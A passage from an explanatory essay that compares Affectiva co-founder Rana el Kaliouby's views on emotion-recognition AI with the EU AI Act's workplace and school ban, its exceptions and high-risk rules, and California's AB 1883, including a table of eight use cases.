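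This limits how far developers can correct their errors, because they first have to know about them. Affectiva's Chinese clients could see that the software was misreading polite smiles, but an employer who receives a wrong score for loneliness may never find out that it is wrong.

If el Kaliouby's FDA idea meant that a company had to prove its emotion scores were accurate enough for hiring before selling them for that purpose, the company would probably fail on present evidence. The result would be much like AI Now's ban, except that approval would remain possible if the evidence improved. Such a strict guardrail would address the scientific objection quite well, but not the objection about consent, since an accurate reading of an unwilling employee is arguably more intrusive than a poor one.

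### Her financial interest and Picard's view

El Kaliouby was still running Affectiva when she spoke to Ford and Amin, and she told Amin that emotion AI was on track to become a multi-billion-dollar industry. Her financial interest is a good reason to check her figures, and the 93% claim holds up poorly. But that interest isn't evidence that she is wrong about drowsy drivers. Weak rules would not have served all her interests, since a strict consent law would have forced less scrupulous competitors to accept limits that Affectiva said it already observed.

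Rosalind Picard, who founded the company with el Kaliouby, expresses more worry in public. *What should we do with Emotion AI?* (Andalibi, Stark and colleagues, 2024) quotes her as saying that some uses of the technology worry her "so deeply" that she is pulling back from things she could be doing. She wants safeguards that protect people if the field is to continue, but she is not asking for a total ban, so the two founders still have a lot in common.

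Picard also helped write the guidelines with Hernandez, as did Daniel McDuff, Affectiva's former director of research. The 12 guidelines fall under four headings: communication, consent, calibration and contingency. El Kaliouby's rule centres on consent, which is only one of the four. The first guideline, under communication, is that nobody should present the software's output as the truth about a person's emotions. Affectiva's app would probably not meet this guideline, since it gave a reading of "100% joy" for a father who was pushing his daughter away from the camera.

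## What the EU AI Act prohibits and how it compares with her line

El Kaliouby has called for regulation without naming the uses of emotion AI that the law should forbid. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, by contrast, prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The 2021 proposal for the Act did not include this ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025). The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the ban, as the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

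Most of the detail comes from the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which the European Commission published two days after the ban began. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the Act differently.

### Smiles, fatigue and feelings

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The definition covers software that judges a writer's mood from the rhythm of her typing, but not software that judges the tone of an article from its words.

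The guidelines distinguish an expression from the feeling behind it, so software that detects a smile is recognising an emotion only if it also infers that the person is happy. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. Affectiva's software both detects expressions and infers emotions from them. If it were used at work, the ban would cover its "joy" score but not the score of 95 for unit 12 from which the software calculates it.

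Employers can still use some systems that detect expressions. A door that opens when someone smiles, like the one at Canon's Beijing subsidiary, would probably fall outside the ban in Europe, because it draws no conclusion about how anyone feels. An airline system that ranked applicants by their smiles would be more likely to be banned. The airline presumably wants the smile as a sign of warmth, and under the guidelines, calling an emotion an "attitude" doesn't avoid the ban.

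The Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, so an alarm for drowsy drivers is not emotion recognition. Attention is harder to classify. A school may not infer its students' interest and attention, but it may track where they look during an online exam. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* warns that software can mistake signs of pain or tiredness for emotions, and that the Act leaves unclear whether moods count as emotions.

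The same analysis raises two larger doubts about what the ban covers. The first is that Article 5(1)(f) mentions emotions but not intentions, so an employer might argue that it can use video calls to predict who is about to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both read the ban as covering intentions. The second doubt is about what counts as biometric data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, uses the term only for data that can establish or confirm who someone is, and a recital of the AI Act ties the Act's meaning to the GDPR's. The Commission prefers a broader meaning. If a court chose the narrower one, the ban might not cover software that scores faces without identifying anyone, as Affectiva's can.

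### Why consent makes no difference

Recital 44 of the Act gives two reasons for the ban. The scientific reason is close to Barrett's objection. The social reason is that employers and schools have power over the people they would be analysing, and could treat them unfairly based on an intrusive reading. The scientific reason applies equally to shops, so the imbalance of power must explain why the ban covers only workplaces and schools.

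The ban has no exception for consent, which fits this reasoning. The 2026 amendments to the same article prohibit AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, but they add no consent test to the ban on emotion recognition at work.

The European Commission interprets "workplace" and "education" broadly. A workplace may be an office, a shop, a car or a video call, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, job applicants and people on probation as well as employees. Education includes vocational training and admissions tests. But a call centre may still analyse its customers' voices for anger, because the ban there protects only the staff.

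The exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so an employer can't use it to justify using emotion AI to look for thieves. An employer may monitor lapses in concentration around dangerous machines, but may not use the data to judge anyone's performance. The medical exception covers help for autistic students and employees. That would suit a successor to el Kaliouby's MIT glasses, though the guidelines limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices. The medical exception doesn't cover general wellbeing, so software that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains prohibited.

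The guidelines also allow some uses of emotion recognition in training that the Act's text doesn't mention. Call-centre agents may practise with it if the results never reach the human resources department and can't affect their jobs. This should ease Michel Valstar's worry about software that teaches doctors a better bedside manner. It also comes close to el Kaliouby's wish for people to get their own data back.

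### Who must comply and what they risk

The ban applies to both providers, which develop or sell a system, and deployers, which use it. It covers an American company that sells in the EU, and a foreign company whose system's results are used there. A person who uses an emotion app privately is not a deployer.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €70 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of up to €140,000.

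### The rules outside work and school

Outside workplaces and schools, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk. The provider must document how it built and tested the system, including the system's accuracy for the groups of people it is meant for. The provider must also declare that the system meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. This is a little like the FDA-style process that el Kaliouby mentioned to Ford, but under the Act the provider issues the declaration itself.

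These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Commission confirms that the duty to tell people about emotion recognition started on 2 August 2026. Deployers must inform people no later than their first exposure to it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives the examples of a wearable device that infers mood and a game that captures a player's expressions. The duty doesn't apply where the law permits emotion recognition to detect or prevent crime.

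Telling people that a system is reading their emotions protects them less than asking for their consent. A shop could meet this duty with a clear notice and then score every customer's face, which el Kaliouby's opt-in rule would forbid. Data protection law might still stop the shop. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices.

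### Eight cases

The middle column gives el Kaliouby's statements or Affectiva's policy. The right-hand column gives the likely result under the Act.

| Case | El Kaliouby or Affectiva | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising tests with paid volunteers | Affectiva's main early business, with opt-in consent | Allowed as high-risk; volunteers must be told |
| Drowsiness alerts for lorry drivers | She promotes them | Allowed; fatigue is not an emotion |
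| Classroom attention scores | She was "especially excited" about education, including measuring attention | Prohibited, even with consent |
| Learning app used at home | Fits her consent rule if the learner opts in | Allowed as high-risk; prohibited if a school requires it |
| Video interviews ranked by face and voice | She spoke warmly of them in 2022 | Prohibited if the software infers emotions |
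| Team-mood dashboard | She was torn, but accepted it with consent and anonymity | Probably prohibited |
| City cameras seeking suspicious behaviour | Affectiva declined; the technology wasn't ready | Possible, with human review |
| Lie detection at borders | Affectiva refused lie detection | High-risk, if other law permits it |

The Act is stricter than el Kaliouby on some uses of emotion AI and looser on others. It forbids scoring students' emotions in class and ranking job candidates by emotion in interviews, both of which she welcomed, and it probably forbids the dashboard too. It leaves room for emotion-reading city cameras and lie detectors at borders, which Affectiva would not supply. The Act and el Kaliouby agree on testing advertisements and detecting drowsy drivers, and largely on the app at home.

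The comparison makes Affectiva look somewhat better than it should, because a company can refuse lawful business for any reason, while a legislature can leave a practice legal without recommending it. The details of a product can also determine whether the ban applies. HireVue now scores only the transcript of an interview, which involves no biometric data, so the ban does not cover it, though the Act still classes software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk.

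### An average mood for the team

The dashboard is a hard case because el Kaliouby proposes, as a safeguard, showing the employer only an anonymous overall score. The European Commission says the Act prohibits systems that monitor a team's emotional tone from faces and voices on video calls, even though their usual purpose is to prevent conflict. But it also says the ban doesn't cover a system that measures the general noise and mood of a crowd, because such a system doesn't infer any particular person's emotions.

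Whether the ban covers a dashboard that shows only a team's average probably depends on how the software calculates it, even if an employer argues that the average is like the mood of a crowd. If the software scores five faces at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 and shows the manager only the average, 70, it has still inferred five people's emotions. A microphone that measured only how loud the canteen was would be different, because it wouldn't infer any individual's emotions. The medical exception wouldn't cover the dashboard either.

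### Cameras that look for suspicious behaviour

Article 5(1)(f) mostly doesn't apply to people walking along a city street, because the street is usually neither their school nor their workplace. The cameras will also film street cleaners and police officers at work. The guidelines allow this in similar security systems if employees are not the target and the deployer protects them from harm.

The more important prohibition is Article 5(1)(d), which forbids software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The guidelines say that this doesn't rule out a system that flags reasonably suspicious, dangerous behaviour in a crowd, provided that a human meaningfully assesses each warning. A camera that flagged a man for looking nervous would be much harder to defend than one that flagged him for drawing a knife.

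If the software infers from someone's movements that he intends to attack, it also counts as emotion recognition, because the definition includes intentions, and it is high-risk. Passers-by might never learn of it, because of the exemption for detecting crime. If the cameras also identified people in real time for the police, a separate, much stricter rule would apply.

The city that approached Affectiva was worried about school shootings, but the legal analysis is different inside a school. The guidelines class software that infers that a student is furious and about to become violent as emotion recognition, so a school would need the safety exception to use it. Preventing a shooting protects life, but the school would also have to show that the monitoring was strictly necessary, that it was limited in time and scale, and that nothing less intrusive would work. It would struggle to show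 this for permanent analysis of every pupil's face. El Kaliouby's worry that such a system could be used to discriminate applies both inside and outside schools. Human review only partly addresses it, because the reviewer sees only the people the software flags.

### El Kaliouby and iMotions on the ban

El Kaliouby is not known to have commented publicly on the prohibition, so it is unclear whether she supports it. A footnote in the guidelines on the benefits of emotion recognition in areas such as medical care cites a 2007 paper on autism that she wrote with Picard and the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen. The paper was written long before the Act and is not evidence of what she thinks of it.

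iMotions, which sells Affectiva's software, has published its own position. It accepts that its analysis of faces and voices counts as emotion recognition under the Act. It argues, however, that the ban doesn't cover university research merely because the volunteers are students, since researchers are not analysing them in their role as students. It makes the same argument for employees who take part in studies run by their company's research division. It advises customers to avoid research during lectures or exams until the law is clearer, and says that all participants must consent.

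The argument about students is reasonable, because a volunteer in a psychology experiment doesn't risk her grades. The argument about employees is weaker, because the guidelines define a workplace by the tasks an employer assigns, and someone whose boss asks her to watch an advertisement on camera may find it hard to refuse. iMotions also has a commercial interest in keeping its customers. It drafted its statement before the guidelines appeared and said it might revise the statement.

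### Too narrow or too burdensome

Several critics want a wider ban. EPIC (2024) told the Dutch regulator that governments should ban emotion recognition in all contexts. The HKS Student Policy Review objects that the Act leaves marketing out. The EU's data protection authorities had earlier recommended a general prohibition with exceptions for health and research. Marda and Jakubowska criticised the 2021 proposal, which treated most emotion recognition as low-risk, so the final Act partly addresses their criticism.

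Lie detection at borders is the best example for these critics. A traveller has at least as much to lose by refusing as an employee does, and the software is no more reliable at a border than in an office. Both reasons in recital 44 seem to support a ban there too. Defenders of the Act can reply that the duties for high-risk systems will expose poor ones, but those duties are still a year away, and an authority with an older system has until 2030 to comply. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs to change.

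Others think the Act asks too much of developers. Valstar objects to the breadth of the ban. Lawmakers themselves conceded a more general problem in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" because of late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The complaint is fair, since a small company can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. It supports postponing the high-risk duties, but it isn't an argument against the ban, which an employer can obey by not using the software.

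### California's AB 1883

California now has its own workplace rule, Assembly Bill 1883. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to read an individual employee's emotional state or to collect data from the nervous system, HR Dive reports, so an anonymous team average might be allowed. Employers may still use other surveillance tools, including for safety. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, though Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* notes that this could add up. If each employee counted as one violation, a company that scanned 200 people would owe up to $100,000. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, quotes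 Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for a health company and welcomed the governor's new AI laws. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy.
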